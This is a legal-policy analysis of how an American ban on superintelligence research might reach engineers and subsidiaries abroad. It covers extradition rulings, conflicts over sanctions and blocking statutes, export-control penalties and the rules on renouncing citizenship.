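Duggan moved to Australia in 2002 after leaving the Marines and became an Australian citizen. American prosecutors accuse him of helping to train Chinese military pilots in South Africa between 2009 and 2012. The Federal Court of Australia's *Duggan v Attorney General of Australia* (2026) lists four charges: conspiracy, two violations of the Arms Export Control Act, and conspiracy to launder money. All but the first carry up to 20 years in prison.

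Duggan's emails to Su Bin, a Chinese recruiter, had drawn investigators' attention, according to an Agence France-Presse story in Noovo Info's *L'Australie bloque l'extradition d'un ancien Marine vers les États-Unis* (2026). An American court had convicted Su in 2016 of hacking defence contractors. The indictment against Duggan dates from 2017, when he was living in China. Australian police arrested him in October 2022, shortly after he returned to Australia, and the indictment became public only after that.

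A magistrate found Duggan eligible for extradition in May 2024, and the attorney-general approved it that December. Duggan challenged the decision in court and lost in April 2026, as The Star's *Former US Marine pilot loses appeal against extradition from Australia* (2026) reported. A new legal challenge stopped the extradition on 4 December, after officers had taken him to Sydney airport. A judge ordered the government not to hand him over before 5 p.m. on 11 December. A person close to the case told Agence France-Presse that Duggan's side was arguing the government had missed a 60-day deadline for removing him.

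Even with a cooperative ally, the United States has spent more than four years trying to bring one man to trial. That would be far too slow to stop a training run, so extradition could support a superintelligence ban mainly by deterring other engineers.

One part of the April ruling would help American prosecutors, because it allows extradition for conduct that Australia outlawed only later. Australia had relied partly on offences it created in 2018, years after the alleged training. Duggan argued that his conduct had to be a crime in both countries when it happened, but the judge ruled that Australian law compares the two countries' offences as they stand when the extradition request arrives. An American in Sydney could therefore do AI work that the United States banned but Australia allowed, and face extradition for it years later if Australia had since passed its own ban.

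### Companies that sold through Asian subsidiaries

In July 2025, Cadence Design Systems, a California company that makes chip-design software, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million in criminal and civil penalties. Staff at its Chinese subsidiary had helped sell its products to a Chinese military university that the Commerce Department had blacklisted, and had recorded the customer under another name.

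In February 2026, Applied Materials, a California maker of chip equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million. It had sent equipment through its South Korean subsidiary to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, without the licences it needed.

Officials collected this money without having to arrest anyone in Shanghai or Seoul. A superintelligence ban that made a California company responsible for its London subsidiary would have the same advantage. But both cases concerned American products, so they are weaker evidence about a subsidiary that develops its own methods on British computers.

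The penalties were also modest for companies of this size. Cadence's came to about 3 percent of its 2024 revenue, and Applied's to less than 1 percent of its 2025 revenue. A company that expected superintelligence to make it dominant might accept a fine on that scale. The threat of dissolution in the Sanders-Casar bill would be harder to accept.

### Extradition from Britain

The dual criminality rule would protect the engineer in London from extradition today because Britain has no ban. If Britain passed its own ban, it could still refuse to extradite the engineer, depending on how far that ban reached.

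The leading case is the UK Supreme Court's *El-Khouri v Government of the United States of America* (2025). American prosecutors accused Joseph El-Khouri, a British and Lebanese national living in Britain, of making nearly $2 million from inside information about mergers of American companies. He allegedly obtained the information in Britain and traded on it through a British broker. Almost the only thing he allegedly did in the United States was pay for a friend's hotel room.

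Insider dealing is a crime in Britain too, and two lower courts approved his extradition. They accepted that his conduct counted as taking place in the United States because American markets were likely to feel its effects. The Supreme Court overruled them and discharged him. Under its reading of the Extradition Act 2003, a judge should work through an American request as follows:

1. The judge asks where the person physically was when they did the acts, and ignores where the effects occurred.
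2. If the person was in the United States, the judge asks whether the same acts would be a crime if someone did them in Britain.
3. If the person was outside the United States, the judge swaps the two countries. Acts done in Britain become acts done in the United States, and the judge asks whether British law would punish them even though they happened abroad.

The offence must also carry at least 12 months in prison in both countries. The court said the principle was to allow other states "the jurisdiction which we claim for ourselves but no more".

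After the swap, the engineer is someone who works at an American lab on a system that British law forbids. A British ban that covered only work in Britain would not apply to that work, so Britain could not extradite the engineer. The table shows the probable result for an American who did some forbidden work in California and then more in London.

| British law | Extradition for the California work? | Extradition for the London work? |
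| --- | --- | --- |
| No ban | No | No |
| Ban on work in Britain only | Yes | No |
| Ban that also covers British nationals abroad | Yes | Probably |

The last answer is uncertain because the court did not need to decide whether a judge should swap nationalities as well as places. If Britain had a suitable ban, British prosecutors could also try the engineer. A British judge can refuse extradition if much of the conduct took place in Britain and a trial there would be fairer.

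Renting computers in Texas might bring an engineer's work under the American ban, but a British judge would still consider where the engineer was working.

The ruling makes the wording of any international agreement more important. If a treaty required each member only to ban superintelligence on its own territory, the engineer could break American law in London without becoming extraditable. A clause like the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which makes members apply their bans to their own nationals abroad, would largely solve this problem.

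The research ban in Hawley's S. 321 carries only fines and the loss of benefits, so Britain could not extradite an American for breaking it. Congress would have to add a prison term of at least a year to make extradition possible.

Clifford Chance's *UK Supreme Court narrows test for extradition* (2025) predicts that the ruling will limit American extradition requests over acts in Britain, and suggests that it casts doubt on some requests that courts granted earlier. Australia's treaty with the United States, by contrast, gives the Australian government discretion to extradite someone for an offence committed outside American territory, even if Australian law would not punish similar conduct outside Australia. The United States has no extradition treaty with the United Arab Emirates, so the extradition of an engineer in Abu Dhabi would depend on the Emirati government.

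When a foreign country has no matching law, prosecutors can sometimes charge a different crime. In 2018, at the request of the United States, Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese company Huawei, for allegedly misleading a bank about Huawei's business in Iran. Canada no longer had matching sanctions on Iran, but a Canadian judge ruled in 2020 that lying to the bank could amount to fraud in Canada. An engineer who broke into a former employer's computers to copy a model might face extradition in the same way, but one who only accepted a job in London would not.

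### Pressure on someone who stays abroad

American courts cannot hold a criminal trial for a defendant who has never appeared. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *Crosby v. United States* (1993), although a trial can continue if the defendant flees after it begins. Prosecutors could still obtain an indictment against the engineer, keep it sealed and wait for the engineer to travel home. An indictment also satisfies the deadline for bringing charges, five years for most federal crimes, so the engineer could not avoid prosecution by staying abroad until the deadline passed.

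The engineer might also risk arrest on holiday abroad. American officials can ask Interpol, the international police organisation, to circulate a request for an arrest. Each country decides how to respond, and some have looser extradition rules than Britain's.

The State Department could revoke the engineer's passport. In *Haig v. Agee* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld its revocation of the passport of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer living in West Germany who was trying to expose the agency's officers around the world. The Court held that the government could restrict travel likely to cause serious damage to national security or foreign policy. The department can also revoke the passport of someone who faces a federal felony arrest warrant, a ground that would be easier to prove.

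Losing a passport would make the engineer's life difficult but would not stop the research. Agee later travelled on passports from Grenada and Nicaragua. Britain might let the engineer stay, and someone with a second nationality could use their other passport.

Assets are easier to reach. A court can rule against an absent defendant in a civil case, and the government can then collect from a bank account, house or shares in the United States, as the law in the *Blackmer* case allowed. A researcher who had left a California company might still own a lot of its stock. But British courts do not enforce other countries' penal laws, so the engineer's London flat and salary would be safe from an American fine.

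The government could put more pressure on the lab than on the engineer. In April 2018, the Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company that had broken an earlier settlement over sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE depended on American parts, so it stopped its main operations within weeks. In June, it agreed to pay $1 billion, place another $400 million in escrow, replace its board and accept compliance monitors chosen by the department.

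A London lab that needed American chips, cloud computing or customers would be vulnerable to the same threat. It might dismiss the engineer or abandon the project long before an extradition case reached court. The threat would be weaker against a lab that already had its chips and relied on a government for money.

### Finding out what someone did in London

Investigators built the case against Ho largely inside the United States. Guey's plea deal helped them, and they had emails in which Ho asked a Westinghouse engineer to help find recruits but added, "do not openly announce this news". On the day of Ho's arrest and the day after, FBI agents questioned his consultants at home in several states. They took six desktop computers and a laptop from one house in Colorado.

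The permit system had also produced useful evidence. In 2013, Ho sent the Energy Department two letters about his work. Officials replied that the activities in one letter needed no special permission. The activities in the other were closer to what the consultants later described, and the department never approved them.

In London, the FBI could not search a home or compel anyone to answer questions. It would need mutual legal assistance, the formal process governments use to collect evidence for each other. American prosecutors would send a request through the Justice Department to Britain's Home Office, which would check it and pass it to the police, another agency or a court. British officials would gather the evidence and send it back, often months later.

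British law allows a court to take a witness's evidence for a foreign criminal case even when the conduct would be legal in Britain, but officials can decline the request. A search is harder to obtain because police can normally get a warrant to search the lab only if the conduct would be a serious enough crime had it happened in England. A British ban that applied only within Britain would meet that condition, so British police could search the lab for American prosecutors even if Britain could not extradite the engineer.

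American investigators could collect some evidence without British help:

- **Company records.** A court could order a California parent to hand over documents it controls, including those of its London subsidiary.
- **Emails and cloud data.** A 2018 law requires American providers to produce data they control even if they store it abroad. Investigators would still need a warrant or other legal order.
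- **Tax records.** Americans abroad must report their worldwide income, which could reveal a foreign employer. Investigators generally need a court order to use tax returns in a criminal case that isn't about tax.
- **Public traces.** Engineers announce new jobs, publish papers and speak at conferences.

Most of this evidence would prove that the engineer worked at the lab, which is rarely a secret. Proving what the engineer worked on would be much harder, especially if the lab had no American parent and ran its own computers. Suppliers and neighbours may notice a large training run because it requires many chips and a great deal of electricity, but a small test of a better training method may leave no trace outside the building.

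Advice leaves even less evidence. One of Ho's consultants told the FBI that he had tried to recreate his old Westinghouse presentations from memory, which is how investigators learned of it. In a London lab, the most likely witnesses would be colleagues, who might have broken the same law and would have little reason to talk unless prosecutors offered them immunity or a reward.

### The people missing from the record

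These cases cannot show how often Americans break such laws, because nobody knows how many violations went unnoticed. They also overrepresent people with strong ties to the United States or its allies. Ho had a house in Delaware, and Griffith flew to Los Angeles. Duggan lived in China for years and was arrested only after he returned to Australia. An American who kept quiet and stayed in China would probably not appear in the record.

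The US government has identified some suspects abroad whom it has not convicted. In 2014, prosecutors in Pittsburgh charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, including Westinghouse. More than two years later the case had not progressed, because the United States has no extradition treaty with China. David Hickton, the prosecutor who brought it, told the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette that the indictment had still changed China's behaviour, and pointed to a 2015 agreement between Barack Obama and Xi Jinping to stop commercial hacking. Hickton had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the agreement does not show that the five officers stopped hacking.

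The record also leaves out people who obeyed the law or gave up doubtful work before anyone charged them. According to Lawfare, some staff left Project Raven when DarkMatter took it over, though not necessarily for legal reasons. One of Ho's consultants quit in 2014 after reading that China was accused of hacking American companies. A superintelligence ban might have its largest effect on similar people, who would turn down a job in London because it could cause trouble later. They would not appear in court records, so measuring that effect would require data on where researchers chose to work.

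## How other governments have answered American claims

In August 1982, Britain's trade secretary forbade four companies to obey an American embargo. Some had American parent companies, so they would break either British or American law whatever they did. A superintelligence ban that applied directly to an American company's London subsidiary could provoke a similar order. An American engineer working abroad could expect much less help from foreign governments, which have fought American control of local companies since the 1960s but generally accept that the United States may regulate its own citizens.

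### Fruehauf's trailers

In the mid-1960s, the French truck maker Berliet ordered trailers and other equipment from Fruehauf-France and planned to export them to China, which was under an American embargo. Fruehauf-France was a French company, but shareholders linked to the Fruehauf Corporation of Detroit owned most of it. American officials began investigating whether the order breached the Trading with the Enemy Act, and Fruehauf's international arm told the French company to cancel the order.

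Berliet refused to release Fruehauf-France from the contract and threatened to sue. According to Quimbee's *Fruehauf Corp. v. Massardy*, Berliet accounted for 40 percent of Fruehauf-France's exports, and cancelling the contract could have cost the company more than five million francs in damages. If the company had then collapsed, more than 600 French employees would have lost their jobs. The company's president, Raoul Massardy, resigned, and he and the French minority directors went to court.

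The American directors argued that a judge could not interfere in the company's management to help a minority. The commercial court disagreed and appointed a temporary administrator to run the company and complete the contract. The Paris court of appeal upheld the decision in May 1965. The US Treasury did not pursue the matter, reasoning that the American owners no longer controlled the company.

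An American parent therefore controls a subsidiary only as far as the host state's courts allow. But the French directors had a case partly because French investors owned about a third of Fruehauf-France. A London lab wholly owned by a California company would have no British shareholders who could sue. A judge would also find it harder to keep an AI lab running than a trailer factory if the lab's models and computing came from California.

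### The Siberian pipeline

In *Collective Goods, Mobile Resources, and Extraterritorial Trade Controls*, Abbott (1987) called the pipeline dispute of 1982 the "most violent dispute over extraterritoriality in the history of American trade controls". The Soviet Union was building a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. After Poland's communist government declared martial law, President Reagan stopped American companies from selling equipment for the project. This blocked General Electric from exporting rotors for compressors that European companies were to supply (Congressional Research Service, 1982).

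In June 1982, Reagan extended the ban to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that made equipment under American licences. The extension covered contracts they had already signed.

Britain responded with the *Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980*, which lets a minister forbid businesses in Britain to comply with other countries' trade measures. The minister first has to name the measure in an order. Lord Cockfield, the trade secretary, did this on 30 June 1982 in the *Protection of Trading Interests (US Reexport Control) Order 1982*. He then waited a month for the Americans to compromise before telling the first four companies not to comply. By November, seven companies had received such directions, according to a list a minister later gave Parliament (Hansard 1993).

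Cockfield told Parliament that the embargo interfered with existing contracts and extended American jurisdiction in a way "repugnant in international law" (Hansard, 1982). He later said the jobs at risk were a major reason for the directions. An opposition speaker said the directions would save about 3,000 of them. One of the companies, John Brown Engineering, operated in Clydebank, where unemployment was close to 20 percent. Cockfield also thought it unfair that the United States kept selling grain to the Soviet Union while its allies bore the cost of the pipeline sanctions.

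The French government ordered Dresser (France), a subsidiary of a Dallas company, to deliver compressors it had built for the pipeline. The subsidiary's employees faced French penalties if they refused. On 26 August 1982, it shipped the first three of the 21 compressors. Two hours after the ship sailed, the US Commerce Department asked for an order cutting Dresser (France) off from American goods and technology, and got it the same day. The department later limited the order to oil and gas technology. It also penalised five other companies in France, Italy, West Germany and Scotland.

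*Dresser Industries* (Appleton, 1984) recounts that the American government accused Dresser (France) of bad faith for encouraging the French order. A London lab that wanted to continue its research might similarly ask British ministers to order it to do so. If Congress included a defence in the ban for companies facing conflicting laws, it could deny that defence to any company that had asked for the foreign order.

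Reagan lifted the controls on 13 November 1982, before any American court had decided whether they were lawful. He presented the decision as part of an allied agreement on stricter trade policy, although France denied having joined one. *In the Wake of the Pipeline Embargo* (Cogswell, 1984) cites a study for Congress which concluded that the sanctions had damaged the alliance but had little effect on the Soviet Union. A House committee reported an estimate that American companies had lost more than $850 million in exports and at least 25,000 jobs because of the controls.

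By then a Dutch judge had also rejected the American claim. Sensor Nederland, a Dutch company with an American parent, had refused to deliver geophones, which detect vibrations in the ground, to a French customer buying them for the Soviet Union. In *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (1982), the president of the district court in The Hague ordered Sensor to deliver the goods or pay a daily penalty. The judge held that Sensor was Dutch because it was formed under Dutch law and managed from the Netherlands. The judge also held that the embargo served foreign policy rather than vital American security interests, and that the sale would have no direct effect in the United States.

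### Whether an American-owned company is American

The European Community (1982), the EU's forerunner, sent Washington a legal protest that August. It accepted that a state may make rules for its "nationals, wherever they are", even though such rules sometimes overlap with the host state's authority over its territory. But it objected that the United States was treating companies formed in Europe as American because Americans owned them.

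The protest relied on the *Barcelona Traction* case of 1970, in which the International Court of Justice decided a company's nationality mainly by where it was incorporated and had its registered office. The case supports the European position only indirectly, because it concerned which government could bring an international claim for a company's losses, not which government could regulate the company.

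Kenneth Dam, the deputy secretary of state, gave the American reply in a speech that Cogswell describes. He said that successive presidents and Congresses had asserted jurisdiction over foreign subsidiaries "when substantial American interests" were at stake. The practical argument is that a parent company appoints a subsidiary's directors and pays its bills, so a rule that bound only the parent would be easy to avoid.

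The US Supreme Court had weakened the American position in June 1982, the month Reagan extended the embargo. In *Sumitomo Shoji America v. Avagliano*, it held that a Japanese company's US subsidiary was American because it was incorporated in the United States. The ruling interpreted a treaty with Japan, but it applied the same test the Europeans wanted. The Community also pointed out that the United States punished American companies for joining foreign boycotts, so it could not reasonably expect European companies to join an American one.

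At the time, a draft of the American Law Institute's next restatement offered a compromise. It would have let the United States regulate foreign subsidiaries that Americans substantially owned or controlled, when this was reasonable, but not require them to do anything the host state prohibited. Under that rule, the London subsidiary would have to obey a superintelligence ban unless Britain prohibited it from doing so.

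One European objection to the embargo would be weaker against an AI ban. The Community noted that Reagan had used a foreign policy power and had not claimed that national security was at stake. Congress would surely make that claim about superintelligence, though Britain could still reply that its own government is responsible for deciding how to protect people in Britain.

The Community also argued that goods and technology have no nationality, so American law does not apply to them abroad. On that view, learning its training methods in California would not make the London lab subject to American law. The United States has never accepted this argument, and its export rules still apply to many products made abroad with American technology.

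### The EU blocking statute

In October 1992, Congress barred foreign subsidiaries of American companies from getting licences to trade with Cuba. That month Britain issued *The Protection of Trading Interests (US Cuban Assets Control Regulations) Order 1992*, which forbade businesses in the United Kingdom to obey the Cuba rules without the trade secretary's consent.

Two American laws of 1996 caused a wider dispute because they also applied to foreign companies with no American owner. One let Americans sue foreigners who used property that Cuba had confiscated, and the other authorised sanctions on foreigners who invested in the oil industries of Iran and Libya. The EU answered with Regulation 2271/96, a blocking statute meant to cancel the effect of such laws inside the EU, as the case note *Interpreting an unsatisfactory EU Blocking Statute* explains.

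The EU statute works in four ways:

- Article 5 forbids people and companies in the EU to comply with the foreign laws listed in its annex, according to Elvinger Hoss' *Foreign sanctions* (2022). They can ask the European Commission for permission to comply.
- Article 4 tells EU courts and officials to ignore foreign judgments and orders that enforce those laws. Willkie's *European Court of Justice issues judgment interpreting EU Blocking Statute* (2022) gives an American act on Iran as an example.
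- Article 6 lets a person who loses money because of a listed law sue whoever caused the loss.
- Companies whose interests a listed law affects must tell the Commission within 30 days.

Each member state sets its own penalties. In Germany, the maximum fine for breaking Article 5 is €500,000.

The statute covers any company formed in an EU country, even if Americans own it. It would cover the Dublin subsidiary of a California AI company but not a Dublin branch. It also covers foreigners who live in the EU, so an American engineer in Dublin could in theory break it by obeying American law. The Commission would have to add a superintelligence ban to the annex before the statute applied to it.

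The EU combined its blocking statute with diplomacy. It brought a complaint about the Cuba law to the World Trade Organization, then let the case lapse after the Clinton administration promised waivers. American presidents suspended the right to sue over confiscated Cuban property until 2019. The blocking statute received "little or no attention" until 2018, according to *Risk of violating US sanctions as a ground for force majeure* (Mooring, Hesselink and Padberg, 2021).

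### Why companies obeyed Washington anyway

In May 2018, President Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear agreement with Iran and began restoring American sanctions. That August, the EU added the restored sanctions to the annex of its blocking statute, including the act that makes American parent companies liable for their subsidiaries' business with Iran, but large European companies still left the country.

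Before the French oil company Total pulled out of a gas project in Iran, it explained that American banks took part in more than 90 percent of its financing, American shareholders owned more than 30 percent of it, and it had over $10 billion invested in the United States. A European fine was a small risk by comparison. In 2014, the French bank BNP Paribas had agreed to pay the United States about $8.9 billion for breaking sanctions on Sudan, Iran and Cuba. Noerr's *EU Blocking Regulation vs US secondary sanctions* (2021) describes European companies as increasingly "between a rock and a hard place".

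A company could also avoid a European penalty by ending its Iranian contracts without giving a reason. Telekom Deutschland tried this in November 2018, when it cancelled phone and internet services for the German branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank under American sanctions. Telekom's parent group earned about half its revenue in the United States. The bank sued, and a court in Hamburg asked the EU's Court of Justice how Article 5 applied.

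Advocate General Hogan, who advised the court, considered the statute a blunt instrument but thought its wording protected the bank (Hogan 2021). The Court of Justice of the European Union took a more moderate view in December 2021:

- Article 5 applies even if no American official has ordered the company to do anything.
- A company may normally end a contract without explaining why. But if the evidence suggests that it did so to obey a listed law, it has to prove that it had another reason.
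- A court can cancel a termination that breaks Article 5, but it must consider whether the result would cost the company too much. It should also ask whether the company sought the Commission's permission to comply, which Telekom had not done.

Agence Europe's *EU blocking statute can be invoked in civil proceedings* emphasised that private parties could now use the statute to defend their contracts. However, the Court of Justice's ruling lets a company argue that losing its American business would harm it disproportionately. Permission from the Commission to comply with the American rules is hard to get. According to Lupicinio's *Judgment of the Court of Justice on Case C-124/20*, the Hamburg court believed that a mere risk of economic loss was not enough to obtain it.

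Nord Stream 2, another Russian gas pipeline, this one to Germany, shows how much American leverage had grown since 1982. In December 2019, Congress authorised sanctions on ships laying its pipe, and Allseas, the Swiss-Dutch contractor, stopped work within a day. Congress added further sanctions in January 2021 (Voetelink 2022, *Limits on the Extraterritoriality*). Russian ships finished the pipeline that year. The EU objected to the sanctions but never added them to the blocking statute's annex, so the statute did not bar Allseas from complying.

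A London AI lab that needed American customers, chips or cloud computing would probably comply, as Total and Allseas did. The California company's subsidiary would have an even stronger reason to comply, because its parent could dismiss its directors. British ministers could prevent this only with a penalty that companies feared as much as losing their American business.

### China's blocking laws

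In January 2021, China's commerce ministry issued rules against foreign laws that improperly stop Chinese companies from trading with third countries. Paul Hastings' *China expands legal toolkit to counter foreign extraterritorial jurisdiction* places them at the start of a series of measures. Under the rules, the ministry can forbid people in China from complying with a foreign law, and Chinese companies can sue those who comply anyway. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law followed in June 2021. It lets the government freeze assets and refuse visas, and forbids organisations from helping to carry out discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese citizens and companies.

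China went further in April 2026 with State Council Decree 835, which has 20 articles on foreign extraterritorial jurisdiction. Xinhua's *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026) reports that the decree covers foreign measures that violate international law and harm China's sovereignty, security or development interests, or the rights of its citizens and organisations. White & Case's *China issues new countering improper extraterritorial jurisdiction regulations* says the decree works alongside the earlier laws. The commerce ministry has since issued its first blocking order, against American sanctions, according to Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction*.

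The decree lets officials put foreign organisations on a "Malicious Entity List", impose countermeasures and issue prohibition orders. CTILS's *Legislative Restraint and Administrative Buffering* (2026) points out that it also affirms China's own extraterritorial jurisdiction more explicitly than before. Beijing therefore accepts that a state's law can apply abroad, but rejects American claims that it considers improper.

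If an American ban ordered a US company's Shanghai subsidiary to stop AI research, the ministry could forbid the subsidiary to obey. The parent company could then lose its Chinese business for complying with American law. It might decide to leave China altogether, but that would not suit the ban's supporters if the subsidiary's researchers and models stayed behind with a Chinese buyer.

### China's own controls on AI

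On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would add 14 technologies across several industries to a prohibited list and 26 to a restricted list. Companies could still export technologies on the restricted list if they follow the rules. The prohibited list would include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defence, core government work or critical information infrastructure.

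The draft covers the overseas deployment of AI models that contain restricted technology, but not access through programming interfaces, websites or apps, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A British company could keep using a restricted Chinese model online, but the developer might need a licence to install it on a server in London. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reported that, six days after the announcement, an account linked to Chinese state television said the AI companies DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad.

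These controls reach less far than the pipeline embargo did, because they depend on technology leaving China rather than on who owns a foreign company. They resemble the licence that Congress could require, under a ban, for moving model weights out of California. China would find it awkward to object to that licence while requiring similar ones itself, but it could consistently object to an American order addressed to a company in Shanghai.

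### What Britain could do for the London subsidiary

Britain kept its own version of the EU blocking statute after leaving the EU, but it covers only the listed laws on Cuba and Iran. Ministers would probably respond to a superintelligence ban with the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980, under which they could require the London subsidiary to report any American order it received and direct it not to comply.

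The subsidiary's lawyers might first dispute whether the act applies. A minister can use it only against measures "for regulating or controlling international trade" that damage British trading interests. An embargo on Cuba clearly fits. An American ban on training certain models in any country is less obviously a trade measure, although the act defines trade to include any business activity. A ban that also restricted exports of models or chips would fit better.

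A company that knowingly broke a direction could receive an unlimited fine, but nobody could go to prison. The *Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980* also protects foreigners from prosecution for what they do outside Britain. The California parent could therefore stop sending money, computing power and model weights without breaking British law. Without that support, the London lab might be unable to continue, even though a direction would leave it legally free to do so.

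The act would also protect the lab from some American lawsuits, because it bars British courts from enforcing a foreign judgment for multiple damages, such as the triple damages in Hawley's S. 321.

Between 1980 and March 1993, British ministers made orders under the act in only four disputes, three of them with the United States. The minister who listed them for Parliament said that governments preferred to settle such conflicts through discussion. A Downing Street letter about John Brown Engineering, published by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation, defends the direction to the company but warns that a transatlantic rift would benefit only the Soviet Union and its supporters.

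The American engineer could not rely on the act in the same way, because it applies to people who carry on a business, and an employee normally does not. No direction could force the engineer to stay at the lab. If the United States told its citizens to leave the project, Britain could complain about losing them, but its allies conceded in 1982 that a state may make rules for its nationals abroad.

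### If Britain had a ban too

The table assumes that an American ban covers both the London subsidiary and US citizens abroad.

| Britain's response | London subsidiary | American engineer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Can obey the US ban without breaking British law | Can obey by leaving the project |
| A direction under the 1980 act | Breaks British law if it obeys | Can still leave the project |
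| An equivalent British ban | Must stop under both countries' laws | Must stop under both countries' laws |
| An agreement that accepts US rules for American-owned companies | Must stop under US law, with Britain's consent | Must stop under US law |

An equivalent British ban would remove most of the conflict because Britain would have no trade in superintelligence to protect. But the two bans would have to match. If the American threshold were 10^25 FLOP and the British one 10^26, a training run between the two would be lawful in Britain but illegal under American law. An agreement could settle in advance how to handle such cases, for example by letting British regulators decide them.

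When the United States restricted exports to Russia in 2022, it applied its rules to many foreign-made goods but exempted shipments from countries that adopted similar controls. European governments largely cooperated because they wanted to restrict Russia themselves. In 1982, they had defied Reagan's sanctions on the Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe because they wanted the pipeline built.

Britain's choice would therefore depend largely on whether its government believed superintelligence was dangerous. In 1982, ministers could weigh American foreign policy against jobs in Clydebank, and nobody argued that the compressors endangered people there. A British government that feared superintelligence would want the London lab to stop to protect its own citizens, but one that did not might see the ban as an attempt to close a British industry, especially if British-owned labs could continue.

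The American government might also be less willing to back down. Reagan gave up an embargo that was hurting American exporters and doing little harm to the Soviet Union. A president who thought a training run in London endangered everyone would have a much stronger reason to keep the lab cut off from chips, money and customers, even if that caused a serious quarrel with Britain.

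## Whether people, companies and money stopped or moved

In October 2022, at least 43 Americans held senior posts at Chinese chip companies, and a new US rule required many of them to get a licence or give up part of their work. Some Americans in the industry resigned, others stayed with a different title, and the founder of one leading company later gave up US citizenship.

Controls like these have made some Americans withdraw and have probably made some investors more cautious. It is much harder to show that the foreign work slowed as a result, because companies often found other staff and money. The few careful studies also cover restrictions much narrower than a ban on superintelligence.

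### Americans at Chinese chip companies

The Wall Street Journal found the 43 Americans by checking the filings and websites of 16 Chinese chip companies, according to Jeong, in *What about US export controls... "At least 43 Americans hold executive positions*. Most were chief executives, vice presidents or equivalent. The count leaves out ordinary engineers, companies beyond the 16, and anyone whose employer did not publish their nationality. Gordon (2022), in *Biden’s chip controls may force Chinese-Americans working in China’s semiconductor firms*, roughly estimated that the rule could affect hundreds of Chinese-American executives.

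Americans began leaving within days. Asia Times cited a Taiwanese report that American engineers from the equipment makers KLA, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron were leaving Chinese factories. According to Evertiq, the market research firm IDTechEx said that American staff at the Chinese memory-chip makers YMTC and CXMT had reportedly resigned one after another. Neither report gave a number. The new controls also stopped much of the equipment makers' business with those factories, so some engineers would have had little to do there even without a rule about US persons.

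TechSpot's *The US is allowing some Americans to continue working* later reported that the rule would probably affect fewer Americans than people first feared. Nobody seems to have published a follow-up on the 43 executives, so the share who left is unknown.

The best-documented company is Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment (AMEC), a Shanghai firm that makes tools for chip factories. In 2022, its founder and chairman, Gerald Yin, and six other top managers and researchers were US citizens, according to Mezha. Two American executives, Ni Tuqiang and Yang Wei, later dropped off AMEC's list of "core technical personnel", which shrank from nine people to seven. Shen reported in *China’s top chip equipment maker sees two US executives step aside* that the company cited "personal reasons" and that both remained employees.

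A superintelligence ban could easily produce the same result. A London lab might take an American engineer off the training team but keep them on the payroll, and colleagues could still ask them for advice. Even the broad wording on employment in section 744.6 would help only if investigators could learn of those conversations.

### Giving up citizenship

Yin went further than Ni and Yang by giving up his American citizenship. Yicai Global's *Yin Zhiyao, the founder of China Micro Semiconductor, renounced his American citizenship* (2025) noted that AMEC's annual report for 2022 listed him as an American and its report for 2024 listed him as a Chinese national. China does not recognise dual nationality, so he could not become Chinese again and stay American. The timing suggests that the chip rule played a part, although as the founder of a Chinese company he might have had other reasons too.

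An American who wants to renounce citizenship must normally take an oath before a US consular officer in a foreign country, and the State Department then has to approve a certificate. Renouncing can also trigger an exit tax. The tax applies to three groups:

- people worth at least $2 million
- people whose average income tax bill over the previous five years was above a set level, which was $206,000 for those who left in 2025
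- people who cannot certify that they obeyed the tax laws during those five years

Anyone in these groups owes tax as if they had sold almost everything they owned the day before giving up citizenship. In 2025, the first $890,000 of gain was exempt. Suppose the engineer in London owned shares worth $5 million in a former employer in California and had paid almost nothing for them. The taxable gain would be about $4.1 million, and the tax at the top 20 percent rate for long-term gains would be about $820,000.

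The engineer would have owed much of that anyway when selling the shares. The main burden is paying early, perhaps on hard-to-sell shares in a private company, though people can defer the tax if they provide security and pay interest. Caixin's *From Silicon Valley to Shanghai* (2026) reports that Yin planned to sell 0.046 percent of AMEC in early 2026 to pay taxes related to the change of nationality. Someone with a senior job at a rich AI lab would find a bill like this unpleasant but affordable, and the lab might pay it.

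Getting another nationality would be a bigger obstacle. Yin was born in China and could return to a former citizenship, but an engineer born in Ohio would probably have to become British first, which usually takes more than five years. Someone who renounced without a second nationality would be stateless. Renouncing also does not erase earlier offences. Duggan is no longer an American citizen but still faces American charges.

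Permanent residents can give up their status more easily than citizens can. They file a form, and the exit tax applies only if they have held a green card in at least eight of the previous 15 years. A French or Chinese researcher with a green card who had worked in California for five years could therefore escape a ban on US persons more easily than an American colleague.

### Scientists under research bans

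Germany provides the closest precedent for making researchers liable for their part in work abroad. Its Stem Cell Act of 2002 allowed scientists to import and use human embryonic stem cells only with a permit, and only from lines that existed before 1 January 2002. Breaking the rule was punishable by up to three years in prison.

The act mainly covered imports and laboratory work in Germany. Scientists with foreign partners were at risk from the general criminal code, which can punish someone in Germany for helping with an act abroad even if the act is legal in the country where it takes place. A biologist in Bonn who advised a Swedish team on cells from a newer line could therefore have committed a crime. Many German professors are also civil servants, and the code covers some of what officials do on duty in other countries.

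In 2006, the German Research Foundation, the country's main public funder of research, complained that the threat of prosecution was isolating German scientists from international projects. In 2008, parliament moved the law's cut-off date to 1 May 2007 and limited the offence to stem cells located in Germany, which largely removed the risk of prosecution for work abroad.

The German case suggests that a criminal law can discourage cooperation even without many prosecutions. But the foundation wanted a looser law, and its complaint did not include a count of scientists who had turned down foreign work. A superintelligence ban could also meet more resistance than the stem cell act did, because AI labs pay far more than biology departments.

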